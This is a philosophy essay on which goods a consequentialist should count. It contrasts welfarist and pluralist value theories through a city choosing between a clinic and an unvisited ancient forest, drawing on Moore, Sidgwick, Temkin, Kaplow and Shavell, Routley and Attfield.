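# Which goods should a consequentialist count?

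## What does it mean for a consequentialist to count a good?

Consequentialism is the view that what one ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. A consequentialist ranks the outcomes of the available options by value and recommends bringing about the best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that "outcome" here covers everything an action brings about, including the action itself.

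Ranking outcomes requires a value theory, an account of which things are good and how much each contributes to the value of an outcome. Consequentialism does not come with one. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, someone who wants as much freedom as possible and someone who cares only about the survival of the human species can all be consequentialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of judging acts by whether they increase the number of goats in Texas, which is an absurd theory but still a consequentialist one.

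Picking a value theory is harder than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who sets speed limits. At first the official wants as few deaths as possible, but everyone on the road will die eventually, so a fatal crash doesn't add to the total number of deaths. The official might then count years of life instead. That explains why a fatal crash is bad, but it also makes a long unhappy life as good as a long happy one. At each step the official wants the best outcome and changes only their view of what makes an outcome good.

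For a consequentialist, to count a good is to hold that more of it makes an outcome better even if nothing else about the outcome improves. Suppose a city has money either to open a clinic in a district that has none or to buy a remote ancient forest that a timber company will otherwise fell. Few people will ever visit the forest. Everyone agrees that the clinic's patients matter, but they disagree about what value saving the forest has, and in particular whether the forest itself counts as a good.

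### Utilitarianism without welfarism

Most people meet consequentialism in the form of utilitarianism, the view that one ought always to promote overall welfare, where welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarianism combines consequentialism with three other claims. The first is welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. The second is impartiality, the view that a given amount of welfare is worth the same whoever has it. The third is aggregation, which means adding up the value in different lives and comparing the totals, so that enough small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few.

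One can accept some parts of utilitarianism without accepting the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick even more finely, into eleven claims, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used this independence in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), where he set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

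Suppose a member of the city council gives up welfarism because she thinks the forest has value apart from what it does for anybody. She can still judge the decision purely by its outcome, and she can still refuse to favour her own neighbourhood over the district that needs the clinic. She can keep aggregating too, with a small change. Utilitarians usually state aggregation as a sum over lives, but if the forest has value of its own, the sum has to cover everything that has value, including lives.

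Definitions of welfarism differ on whether it allows concern for how welfare is distributed. A person who thinks it bad for welfare to be unevenly distributed is, in a way, looking only at welfare. But on the stricter and more common definition, a welfarist holds that welfare is the only thing good in itself, which rules her out because she also values its even distribution.

### Good as a means and good in itself

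Both sides of the council can agree that the forest is valuable and still disagree about what to write down, because "valuable" has two senses. Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) blamed much of the disagreement in ethics on a failure to distinguish the two.

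According to Moore, to call a thing good as a means is to judge both that it will have a certain effect and that the effect is good in itself. The first judgement is a causal claim, which holds only in the right circumstances. An old forest upstream of a reservoir keeps silt out of drinking water, but the same forest on an uninhabited island keeps silt out of water that nobody drinks. The claim that ancient forests are good in themselves, if true, holds for the island forest as well.

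Moore also named two mistakes that follow from confusing the senses. One is to assume that nothing has intrinsic value unless it is possible to get it. The other is to assume that whatever is necessary must have intrinsic value. On all the views at issue, the clinic, as a building with a staff and a stock of medicines, has no intrinsic value, but it leads by a short causal path to something that does. The second mistake is tempting here because the district badly needs the clinic. How much people need a thing is no evidence of whether it deserves its own line in the ranking, and this also applies to the forest, which they could easily do without.

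### Good for someone

Welfare is a narrower idea than value because it covers only what is good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a painting by Vermeer. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Looking at the painting may be good for us, but that benefit comes from the looking, which is distinct from the serenity. A non-welfare good is anything that makes an outcome better other than by raising someone's welfare. The serenity of the painting, or the age and intricacy of the forest, is a non-welfare good if it improves the world whether or not anyone gains from it.

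Moore thought the phrase "good for" was confused. When a woman says that pleasure is good for her, he argued, she can mean only that the pleasure she gets is good, or that her getting it is good, and "for her" adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes what Moore needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. The dispute matters here because welfarism is a claim about what is good for individuals. If Moore were right, welfarists would have to restate their view as one about which things inside people's lives are simply good, rather than good for those people.

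Philosophers also disagree about what welfare consists in. The standard three-way division of theories comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and on most versions of the theory she doesn't have to know that she got it. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, commonly friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

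An objective-list theorist may still be a welfarist, because every item on her list makes a life go better for the person living it. Value pluralism, the view that there is more than one kind of intrinsic value, can therefore arise within welfare or beyond it. The pluralist on the city council thinks that something beyond welfare counts.

### Three ledgers for one decision

For the clinic, the hedonist counts the pain it relieves, the enjoyable years it adds, and the relief of the patients' families. For the forest, she counts the enjoyment of its few visitors, the pleasure some people take in knowing it is there, and whatever its clean water and cooler air do for people's comfort and health. Most hedonists would also count the pleasures and pains of the animals in the forest, whether or not the pleasures outweigh the pains.

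An objective-list welfarist counts all of this and adds other things that are good for people. Patients who recover can go back to their friendships and their work, which are good for them beyond the pleasure they bring. Ecologists will learn things in the forest, and some visitors will come to appreciate something magnificent.

The pluralist has one further entry, for the forest itself.

The figures below are invented, use arbitrary units, and only illustrate how the accounts differ. Here the pluralist shares the objective-list theorist's view of welfare, though she could equally be a hedonist about welfare and a pluralist about everything else.

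| Entry | Hedonist | Objective-list welfarist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: pain relieved, enjoyable years added | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinic: friendships and work resumed | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Clinic, total** | **100** | **120** | **120** |
| Forest: enjoyment, clean water, cooler air | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Forest: knowledge and appreciation in people's lives | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Forest: the forest itself | 0 | 0 | 50 |
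| **Forest, total** | **60** | **75** | **125** |

With these numbers, both welfarists open the clinic and the pluralist, by a small margin, saves the forest. Changing one number can make all three agree. If the pluralist values the forest itself at 10 instead of 50, the forest's total drops to 85 and she opens the clinic too. Or suppose that the forest protects the whole city's water supply, so that its effects on comfort and health are worth 160 instead of 60. Then all three save the forest, by 160 to 100 for the hedonist, 175 to 120 for the objective-list welfarist and 225 to 120 for the pluralist. A hedonist can therefore be a committed conservationist, though she can value the forest only for its effects on beings that feel.

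This kind of agreement lasts only as long as the causal facts behind it. If an engineer finds a cheap way to filter the water without trees, the hedonist loses most of the case for the forest. The pluralist loses the same entry but still counts the 50 for the forest itself.

Desire theorists are hard to place in the table. Many people who will never go near the forest want it to survive. If every desire counts towards welfare, the forest's survival benefits those people directly, even if they never hear of it, so a desire theorist can assign a large value to an unvisited forest and still be a welfarist. But some desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, so for them the survival of a distant forest does nothing for the welfare of a person who merely wants it to survive.

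### A different objective, the same instruction

The pluralist has changed the objective, which is the measure of value that a maximiser tries to make as high as possible. Let *W* be the total welfare in an outcome and *N* the total value of its non-welfare goods. In the simplest case, where values add, the welfarist's objective is *V = W* and the pluralist's is *V = W + N*. Both still choose the option with the highest *V*.

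A pluralist can also use the rest of the consequentialist method, including its treatment of risk. Consequentialists usually treat a 50% chance of a good outcome as half as good as the outcome itself. If the forest has a 50% chance of surviving a beetle infestation, and is worth nothing if it dies, the pluralist halves its total in the table from 125 to 62.5, as a hedonist would halve hers, and opens the clinic.

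Pluralism is no gentler or less calculating than other forms of consequentialism. If felling one forest would pay for saving two others just like it, and nothing else were at stake, the pluralist would fell it, because she aims to promote the value of forests rather than honour it by leaving each one standing. Counting more goods does not permit her to settle for less than the best, either. Whether one must always do the best, or whether actions are only better or worse by degrees, is a separate question that hedonists also face.

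The instruction to choose the best outcome presupposes that outcomes can be ranked in a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few consequentialists hold certain values to be incomparable and accept that some moral dilemmas have no solution. On their view, there is sometimes no best outcome to choose.

Early defenders of a broad value theory knowingly changed utilitarianism's account of the good while keeping its account of right action. The Oxford philosopher and theologian Hastings Rashdall named the view "ideal utilitarianism". *Rashdall, Hastings* (Skelton 2016) lists the four goods he recognised: virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure. According to *Ideal Utilitarianism* (Skelton 2011), he ranked virtue above intellectual activity and intellectual activity above mere pleasant feeling, but allowed that enough of a lower good could outweigh a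 little of a higher one. Like hedonistic utilitarians, he held that the right act is always the one that, as far as the agent can know, will produce the most good on the whole. He took the foundations of this account from Sidgwick, the leading hedonist of the day, but rejected Sidgwick's claim that pleasure is the only good. These foundations included the principles that a larger good is worth more than a smaller one and that one person's good counts the same as a similar good for someone else.

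Moore defended a similar view with a different list of goods. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he held that by far the most valuable things we know of are "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects".

Rashdall's four goods all belong to conscious beings, so an unvisited forest has no value in itself on his list. He also thought no state of consciousness could have value without some pleasure in it. An objective-list welfarist could accept nearly his whole list as an account of what makes a life go well. Moore went further than Rashdall, arguing in *Principia* that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either.

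Whether to call any of this utilitarianism is a matter of taste. Ewing, in *Utilitarianism*, used the word in a wide sense that doesn't require any particular theory of what is good. Quinton, in *Utilitarian Ethics*, thought that Moore and Rashdall, though consequentialists, were "not really utilitarians at all", because neither took pleasure or happiness as the criterion of value.

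## Why might welfare be the only thing that counts?

The pluralist on the city council gave the forest 50 points for its own sake, and both welfarists gave it none. Henry Sidgwick made the classic argument for giving it none. He held that beauty, knowledge and freedom are worth pursuing only for what they do for conscious beings.

### Sidgwick's cool hour

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick granted that food and rest keep people alive. But bodily processes, viewed simply as movements of particles, seemed to him neither good nor bad, and he could see no reason to want them to last longer. If human life is good, its goodness must therefore lie in consciousness. It can't lie in all consciousness, because some of it is painful. Sidgwick remarked that if all life were as undesirable as parts of his own had been, he would think it simply bad to preserve it. He concluded that the ultimate good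 is "Desirable Consciousness".

Sidgwick thought that nothing is good without some relation to consciousness. We call a landscape good because it is beautiful, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that no one could ever contemplate. (Moore quoted Sidgwick on this point in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, in order to reject his view.) On Sidgwick's view, a forest with no animals in it, on an island that no one will ever see, has no value.

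This leaves open which conscious states are desirable. Perhaps knowing the truth is a better state than believing a comfortable falsehood, even if it is less pleasant. Sidgwick answered that someone who prefers the truth wants something outside his consciousness, namely a certain relation between his mind and the facts. Suppose a man chooses painful knowledge over "half-reliance on generally accredited fictions", and later learns that what he took for knowledge was false. He will think that he chose badly. If he had wanted only the conscious states, the discovery could not make his choice a mistake, because it does not change what those states were. Similarly, a man who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude may admit that servitude would feel better, because what he hates is the relation between his will and a master's.

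Sidgwick saw that one could accept all this and count such relations as part of a good conscious life. Benevolence would then mean promoting truth, beauty and freedom for people as well as happiness, which is roughly what objective-list theorists now believe. Sidgwick rejected this view because he thought that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrowed from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance of these things only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings.

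Sidgwick was reporting how things seemed to him, and he admitted that some cultivated people saw them differently, so he added an argument from common sense. He claimed that people praise the ideal goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. Nobody would go on wanting a particular social order if they were certain that it did nothing for happiness. Science gets the most honour when it proves useful, and people grumble about research that looks as if it never will. When people attacked a whole line of research, as they had vivisection in Sidgwick's day, both sides generally argued "on an avowedly utilitarian basis".

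The match between what people praise and what gives them pleasure is weak evidence that only welfare counts, because a pluralist would expect it too. If people enjoy beauty and discovery partly because these things are good, then better examples of them will tend to give more pleasure. The vivisection dispute is better evidence, because anyone who valued knowledge for its own sake had a strong reason to say so there. However, people in a public dispute also choose arguments that their opponents already accept.

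Sidgwick also tried to explain why so many people resist hedonism. The word "pleasure" makes them think of the coarser kinds, and "happiness" makes them think of selfishness. Many pleasures also come only to people who want something other than pleasure. A scholar who cared only about enjoyment would probably enjoy scholarship less. So it is rational for a hedonist to pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes most of the time, and to consider happiness when deciding how far to go. This is a good explanation of why people might believe in other goods even if there were none, but it doesn't show that there are none.

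Sidgwick's last argument challenges pluralists to say how much truth is worth compared with beauty, and how much of either is worth a given amount of pain. He had looked for a systematic answer and found none that he thought deserved serious consideration. If nobody can give one, pluralism will be hard to use, but it could still be true.

Sidgwick argued that nothing has value apart from consciousness, and a welfarist needs only this claim to deny that the unseen forest has value. His further claim, that only pleasure makes consciousness desirable, matters only to hedonists.

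### Better for whom?

Many welfarists would offer a shorter argument by asking how the forest could make the world better if it makes it better for nobody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin called the principle behind this question the Slogan. It holds that one situation can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Temkin interpreted this strongly, to mean that an outcome that is better for nobody is not better in any respect.

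Temkin found people relying on the Slogan throughout philosophy and economics. Economists rely on it when they call it irrational to pass up a change that would help some people and hurt nobody. Robert Nozick seemed to rely on it when he defended private ownership of previously unowned things, provided that no one else ends up worse off. The levelling-down objection also gets much of its force from the Slogan. The objection is that there is nothing good about achieving equality purely by making some people worse off. Temkin complained that people almost never state the principle or argue for it, and just ask the rhetorical question instead.

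The Slogan faces a problem when a choice determines who will exist. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit described a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live only to forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will not have the disease and will live to eighty. Most of us think it would be worse if Clare didn't wait. But it wouldn't be worse for the child she conceives now, whose life would probably be well worth living and who would otherwise never exist. If nobody else is affected, it is worse for no one, so the Slogan wrongly implies that it isn't worse at all. Temkin used this kind of case against the Slogan, though he thought there was an even stronger objection, which is that it matters whether people fare as well as they deserve.

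A defender of the Slogan can reply that coming into existence may itself benefit a person. In that case, waiting is better for the child who would live to eighty. But then we benefit every happy person we create, and the defender has to explain how existing can be better for that person than an alternative in which they would not exist to be worse off. Ramsay also defended the Slogan against Temkin in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005), arguing that it does not conflict with freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights in the way Temkin supposed.

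Crisp (2022) draws a different lesson from cases like Clare's. He thinks they make it hard to deny a duty of impersonal beneficence, a duty to produce the most happiness overall, other things equal, whoever ends up having it. We can have this duty as well as duties to help the particular people who do or will exist. Crisp also allows that other principles might sometimes outweigh it, including one about the value of creating great art, so accepting impersonal beneficence doesn't by itself make someone a welfarist.

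Welfarists can get the right answer in Clare's case by comparing totals, since eighty good years contain more welfare than forty. But once they agree that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody, they can no longer dismiss the forest by asking who would miss it. They can still insist that outcomes with the same welfare are equally good, but that claim restates welfarism, so it needs separate support.

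Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, based a case for welfarism on the idea of caring. He argued that a thing has moral value if it would draw a suitable response from an observer who is properly informed, rational and benevolent, and whose mind is no more complicated than that requires. He defined benevolence as impartial care, for its own sake, for the welfare of conscious creatures, and concluded that welfare is the only essential moral value. I suspect many welfarists are moved by something like this, since people naturally see morality as concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly. But the conclusion depends heavily on how he defined benevolence, and a pluralist will ask why an observer who knows everything relevant about a forest should care only about the conscious creatures in it.

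### An outcome that everyone prefers

Economists have a more formal argument, based on a version of the Pareto principle which holds that if everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that a method violates this principle if its verdicts do not depend solely on individuals' utilities. A method based only on welfare, including how evenly it is spread, still counts as welfarist.

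In the proof, let *V(x)* be the value that a method assigns to an outcome *x*, where an outcome is a complete description of the world, and let each person's utility measure their welfare.

1. Since the method is not welfarist, there must be two outcomes, *x* and *y*, in which each person has exactly the same welfare but which the method values differently. Say that *V(x)* is greater than *V(y)*, and call the gap *g*.
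2. Take something that everyone wants more of, such as money, and give each person in *y* a little extra. Call the result *y+*. Everyone is better off in *y+* than in *y*. Since *x* and *y* were equally good for everyone, everyone is also better off in *y+* than in *x*.
3. Assume that *V* is continuous in this good, so that a small enough change in the amount people have makes only a small change in *V*. Then we can choose an extra amount so small that *V(y+)* exceeds *V(y)* by less than *g*.
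4. It follows that *V(y+)* is still lower than *V(x)*. The method ranks *x* above *y+*, although everyone prefers *y+*.

Suppose a city has 1,000 residents with a total welfare of 10,000, and none of them has any feelings or wishes about a forest on a distant, empty island. A pluralist who values the forest at 50 scores the outcome with the forest at 10,050 and the outcome without it at 10,000. If each resident in the outcome without the forest also gets a treat worth 0.01 units of welfare, that outcome's score rises to 10,010. Every resident is then better off without the forest, but the pluralist still ranks that outcome lower. She would rank it higher only if the treat were worth more than 0.05 to each resident, for a total gain of more than 50.

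The result applies to much more than forests. Kaplow and Shavell used it against ideas such as that rewards should follow merit and that the punishment should fit the crime. They later wrote that the economist Kotaro Suzumura thought it posed a "devastating question" for all non-welfarist values.

A pluralist could avoid conflict with the Pareto principle by giving up continuity. She could let the forest break ties between outcomes with the same total welfare, but never outweigh any difference in welfare, however small. Whenever everyone is better off, total welfare is higher, so she will always prefer that outcome. But then saving the forest would not justify even one extra headache, and few people who believe in the value of forests will accept that.

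Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the result for a single society whose members have fixed utility functions, but objected that social choice theorists mean something more by welfarism. For them, a welfarist must use the same rule to turn people's welfare into a ranking, whatever those people's utility functions are. A planner might add up welfare in one country but give extra weight to the worst off in another, because the second country's inequalities began with a conquest. She looks only at welfare within each country, so the proof doesn't rule her out, but she chooses between the two rules on the basis of history. Ruling her out takes further assumptions, such as transitivity (if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*) and an independence requirement.

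Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the objection was correct but beside the point. Someone who wants punishments to fit crimes wants them to fit in her own society, and wouldn't be satisfied if only welfare counted within each society. They seem right. The pluralist on the council counts the forest when she compares two futures for one city, so their result applies to her.

Transitivity matters even within one society. Nebel (2024) stresses in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* that without it, a planner can treat outcomes with the same welfare as equally good in every direct comparison and still let other facts affect her ranking. Kaplow and Shavell ensure transitivity by giving each outcome a number, and a consequentialist who ranks all outcomes in a single order already accepts it.

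The pluralist's remaining option is to reject the Pareto principle. Temkin thought that the principle gets much of its appeal from the Slogan, so someone who has given up the Slogan has less reason to keep the principle. Welfarists have a good answer, which is that one can coherently drop the Slogan for choices about who will exist and keep the Pareto principle for everything else. In Clare's case different people exist in the two outcomes, but in the forest case the same 1,000 residents exist either way.

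So the pluralist has to say that an outcome can be worse even though it is better for everyone. How hard this is to believe depends on how much weight she gives the forest. At 50 points, she favours keeping it only when each of the 1,000 residents would gain less than 0.05 from losing it, and it isn't obviously absurd to think that an ancient forest matters more than 1,000 gains of that size. At 5,000 points, she would keep the forest rather than raise every resident's welfare from 10 to 14, which is much harder to defend. She should also ask what the residents prefer after considering everything they care about. If they are pluralists too, they may all prefer to keep the forest even though each would be better off without it, in which case keeping it would go against nobody's wishes.

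### A longer list

A welfarist may be able to avoid much of this dispute by taking a broad view of what welfare is. The usual starting point is a thought experiment from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences in advance, but once inside you don't know you are in a tank. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not merely feel as if we were doing them, and to be people of a certain kind.

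In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of the academic philosophers who answered the question also said they would not enter the machine, and 13% said they would.

These refusals are imperfect evidence against hedonism. Some people may refuse because they distrust the machine or have children to look after, even if told to ignore such worries. More importantly, the question is about what people would do, which may differ from what would be best for them. A novelist might think that life in the tank would be better for her and still refuse, because she wants her novel to exist. If the thought experiment works, it shows that something besides experience matters, but it leaves open whether it is part of welfare.

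An objective-list theorist says that life is going badly for a woman in the tank, however wonderful it feels, because she has no real friends, is deceived about almost everything around her and has written no novel. In the same survey, about 53% of respondents accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, 19% towards desire satisfaction and 13% towards hedonism, while 20% gave some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one view. Counting only those who endorsed a single theory, the figures for the three theories were 50%, 15% and 10%.) About 970 people answered the question, and only 23% of the philosophers invited to take the survey completed it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The question also didn't cover whether anything besides welfare is good.

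The list theorist moves items from *N* (non-welfare goods) to *W* (welfare). Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem, and a pluralist adds 15 to *N* for the mathematician's new knowledge. The list theorist adds 15 to *W* instead, so the total, *V = W + N*, is the same. If both assign the same values to all knowledge, friendship and achievement, and simply add up the values, they will agree about every choice that involves only those goods.

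The list theorist and the pluralist will still disagree about who has gained. Suppose proving the theorem is worth 15 but makes the mathematician miserable, a harm to her of 10. On the list theorist's account, she is 5 better off. A pluralist can say she is 10 worse off and the world is 5 better, which seems closer to what we ordinarily mean by a sacrifice. The difference also matters to anyone who gives priority to the worse off, because on the list theorist's account the miserable mathematician may no longer count as worse off.

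The problem is more serious with virtue. Sidgwick noted that many Greek philosophers thought a virtuous life remained good for the person living it even in extreme pain. He doubted that a modern thinker would dare to say this of the part of a martyr's life spent under torture. A welfarist who counts virtue as part of welfare and gives it enough weight has to agree with the Greeks.

The long list is also in tension with the Pareto argument. Kaplow and Shavell's result is about what people prefer, and an objective-list theorist counts some things whether or not people want them. Suppose every resident is indifferent between two outcomes, but one contains more knowledge that none of them cares to have. The list theorist ranks that one higher. If we then add a small treat for everyone to the other outcome, everyone prefers it, but by the same four steps she still ranks it lower. Kaplow and Shavell's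 own targets included the view that policy should focus on people's capabilities instead of their utilities. A list theorist can restate the Pareto principle in terms of what is better for people rather than what they prefer, but then she can't claim that it simply respects everyone's wishes.

Some goods don't fit on the list because they are patterns across many lives. Suppose someone thinks it is good for the world to contain many languages. If the last speakers of one language switch to their neighbours' language and their lives go just as well, nobody's welfare has fallen, but the world has one fewer language. Equality is similar, since the gap between a rich person and a poor one is not a feature of either life alone.

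A welfarist could try to redescribe such patterns as benefits to individuals. Nebel points out that his theorems still hold if each person's "welfare value" includes things like which of their rights are respected or how deserving they are. He offers this as a way for people who reject welfarism to use his results. But such a broad notion of welfare is risky for welfarists, because if anything about a person can count as welfare, the claim that only welfare matters rules out little.

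Welfarists can't redescribe a good as part of welfare if it is in nobody's life. Their list of welfare goods can include a visitor's appreciation of the forest or an ecologist's knowledge of it, but every item has to be good for somebody, and nobody visits or studies the forest on the empty island. To say that this forest has no value, welfarists have to return to Sidgwick's judgement that nothing is good without some relation to consciousness.

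## Do beauty, nature, knowledge and virtue have value apart from welfare?

Sidgwick saw no point in producing beauty that nobody could ever see. In *Hedonism*, Moore disagreed and tried to persuade others by describing a choice between two worlds.

### Two worlds nobody sees

Moore imagined two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains whatever you most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined so that nothing jars. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody will enjoy the beauty or recoil from the filth, but Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He added that we would have a positive duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing more valuable.

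He conceded that nobody was likely ever to face such a choice, that in real choices some effects on conscious beings would always matter more than mere beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people there to enjoy it. But he needed only a small difference in value between the worlds. If unseen beauty is worth anything at all, Sidgwick's principle is false, and beauty adds a little value to every outcome that contains it, even if nobody sees it.

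Even if beauty has value apart from welfare, the amount may be very small. In *The Ideal*, Moore called the value of beauty alone negligible compared with the value of being conscious of it. The pluralist on the city council gave the forest itself 50 points and people's knowledge and appreciation of it only 15. If beauty were her only reason for valuing the forest itself, Moore's weighting would reduce those 50 points to less than one, and she would open the clinic.

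Readers may also prefer the beautiful world only because it is nicer to imagine, since Moore's instructions require them to picture the sunsets and the filth. People can sometimes correct for this, as when they enjoy a film about a war without thinking the war was good. One way to check is to make the beauty impossible to picture. Suppose one world contains exquisite patterns of magnetism that no creature could sense, and the other world's magnetic fields are an ugly mess. Anyone who no longer cares which world exists was probably responding to the mental images in Moore's case. A defender of Moore could reply that nothing is beautiful unless some mind could take it in, but that would bring their view closer to Sidgwick's.

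By 1912, Moore had changed his mind. He now thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing could be bad in itself without feeling. On this view, the beautiful world has no value in itself and the heap of filth isn't bad in itself, so neither is better than the other. Moore's original verdict is weak evidence because he devised the test himself and later rejected the verdict he had drawn from it.

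### Awe at a waterfall

Another argument for the value of beauty starts from how people respond to it. A hiker sees a huge waterfall and feels awe. She values the waterfall for itself, not for its usefulness or even for the enjoyment it gives her. Her response seems right, since a companion who shrugged would be missing something. It can be right to value a thing for itself only if the thing is valuable for itself, so the waterfall has intrinsic value.

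A welfarist will want to say that the value lies in the hiker's experience. This fits the thought that a universe of unseen waterfalls would lack whatever made the afternoon worthwhile. But the hiker's awe is directed at the waterfall, and if she marvelled at her own state of mind instead, she would no longer be paying attention to what impressed her.

A middle position can take two forms. An objective-list theorist can hold that appreciating something magnificent is good for the hiker, and that the waterfall is part of this good and not merely its cause. The waterfall then has value only while somebody appreciates it, and the theorist remains a welfarist. A pluralist can hold that the waterfall's value is not part of anyone's welfare but is realised only when a conscious being appreciates the waterfall. Both positions are consistent with the hiker's awe, and both imply that the forest on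 the empty island has no realised value. They differ only over whether the waterfall's value is part of the hiker's welfare.

The argument's step from admiration to the value of outcomes is also too quick. People feel awe at the size of the universe, but that doesn't mean a larger universe would be better. They admire an elegant proof without thinking that the world improved when the theorem became true, since it was always true.

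According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross came to think that a thing deserves admiration only if it is good in itself. He also repeatedly claimed that only states of mind are good. If awe is a kind of admiration, these two views together imply that no waterfall deserves awe. It is easier to believe that a waterfall can deserve awe even if its existence doesn't make the world better.

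### The last person alive

Many people who feel nothing for Moore's unseen sunsets react more strongly when someone sets out to destroy a living landscape. In 1973 Richard Routley (later Sylvan) used this reaction to argue for a new environmental ethic. In Hiller and Kahn's retelling of his case in *Consequentialism and Environmental Ethics*, the last people on earth know they cannot have children. Before they die, they destroy the forests and kill all the wild animals, just for fun. Routley thought they acted wrongly, even though no later human would suffer for it.

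A hedonist can agree with him, because the animals suffer and lose their lives. A cleaner version of the case leaves out the animals. Suppose a disaster has killed every sentient creature except one woman, who is dying. She looks out over a glorious landscape and can press a button that will blow up the planet, with all its remaining plants. Sentient life will never evolve again whatever she does. Most people think she shouldn't press the button, but a maximising hedonist has to say that she should if it would give her a moment's amusement.

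Welfarists reply that we are really judging the woman's character. Only a callous person would want to blow up a living planet, and in ordinary circumstances such a person would be dangerous, because people depend on forests and rivers. So we can condemn her and still accept that this explosion harms nobody.

This is a good explanation of at least part of the reaction. It also satisfies a condition that Hiller and Kahn set for anyone who rejects Routley's verdict. Routley wanted to question human-centred theories, so his opponents can't dismiss the verdict merely because it conflicts with one. This explanation accounts for our distrust of vandals without assuming that plants are worthless.

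We can test how much the account explains by removing the vandal. In this version, the woman dies without touching the button, and an asteroid is on course to destroy the planet an hour later. If it would still be better for the asteroid to miss, the reason can't be anybody's character. Some people will think it would be better, but that intuition is weaker than the horror at the button. The case is now very close to Moore's choice between two unseen worlds, and the main difference is that the thing at stake is alive.

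### Living things and living systems

Robin Attfield is a consequentialist and a biocentrist, which means he thinks every living thing counts morally because it is alive. He holds that the good of each living thing has intrinsic value, and that this good consists in developing the capacities essential to its kind. Plants can grow and reproduce, most animals can also move about and perceive, and human beings can also reason and govern their own lives. In his view, more sophisticated capacities take precedence when capacities conflict, so he doesn't have to treat a blade of grass as the equal of a chimpanzee.

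Attfield calls this good "well-being", and one can read him as a welfarist who thinks unusually many kinds of things have welfare. On that reading, the trees on the empty island count because their lives go well for them, and his dispute with other welfarists is about what can have welfare. Most of them will reply that nothing can go well or badly for a tree, because a tree has no experiences or desires.

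In *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, Carter (2005) argued that Attfield's theory would protect nature badly. Attfield counts the good of possible beings as well as actual ones. He also thinks that meeting someone's unmet basic needs generally does more good than further developing a person who is already flourishing. Carter's argument compares two possible populations for a planet with about as much food as ours. One has a billion people, who all develop their capacities greatly. The other has 25 billion, who have enough food for their basic needs but so little that it stunts their intellectual growth. Attfield's premises seem to favour the 25 billion. They would also favour clearing the habitats of rare plants and animals to make room, because these lack the higher capacities that each extra person would develop slightly.

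Attfield replied that so many people would ruin the ecosystems they lived on and have no privacy. He added that when a species dies out, the world loses all the later generations that would have flourished. Carter answered that these facts could have been different, so a theory that relies on them gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Attfield also suggested that higher capacities take precedence only when they are endangered, and that only an existing creature's capacities can be endangered. Carter found this arbitrary, because Attfield would be counting the growth of possible plants in full but not the autonomy of possible people.

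Carter's objection seriously damages Attfield's theory, but it leaves open whether living things have value. Much of the problem comes from adding up the good of possible people. A hedonist who does this faces a similar problem, since enough barely happy lives will outweigh any number of very happy ones. It also isn't obviously a fault for a consequentialist's advice to depend on the facts. The objection does show that biocentrism may add little to hedonism. Attfield allows that the interests of many creatures may be so slight that they matter only in large numbers, and that the vital interests of more sophisticated beings take priority over them. Where people badly need the land, his theory may treat a forest much as a hedonist would.

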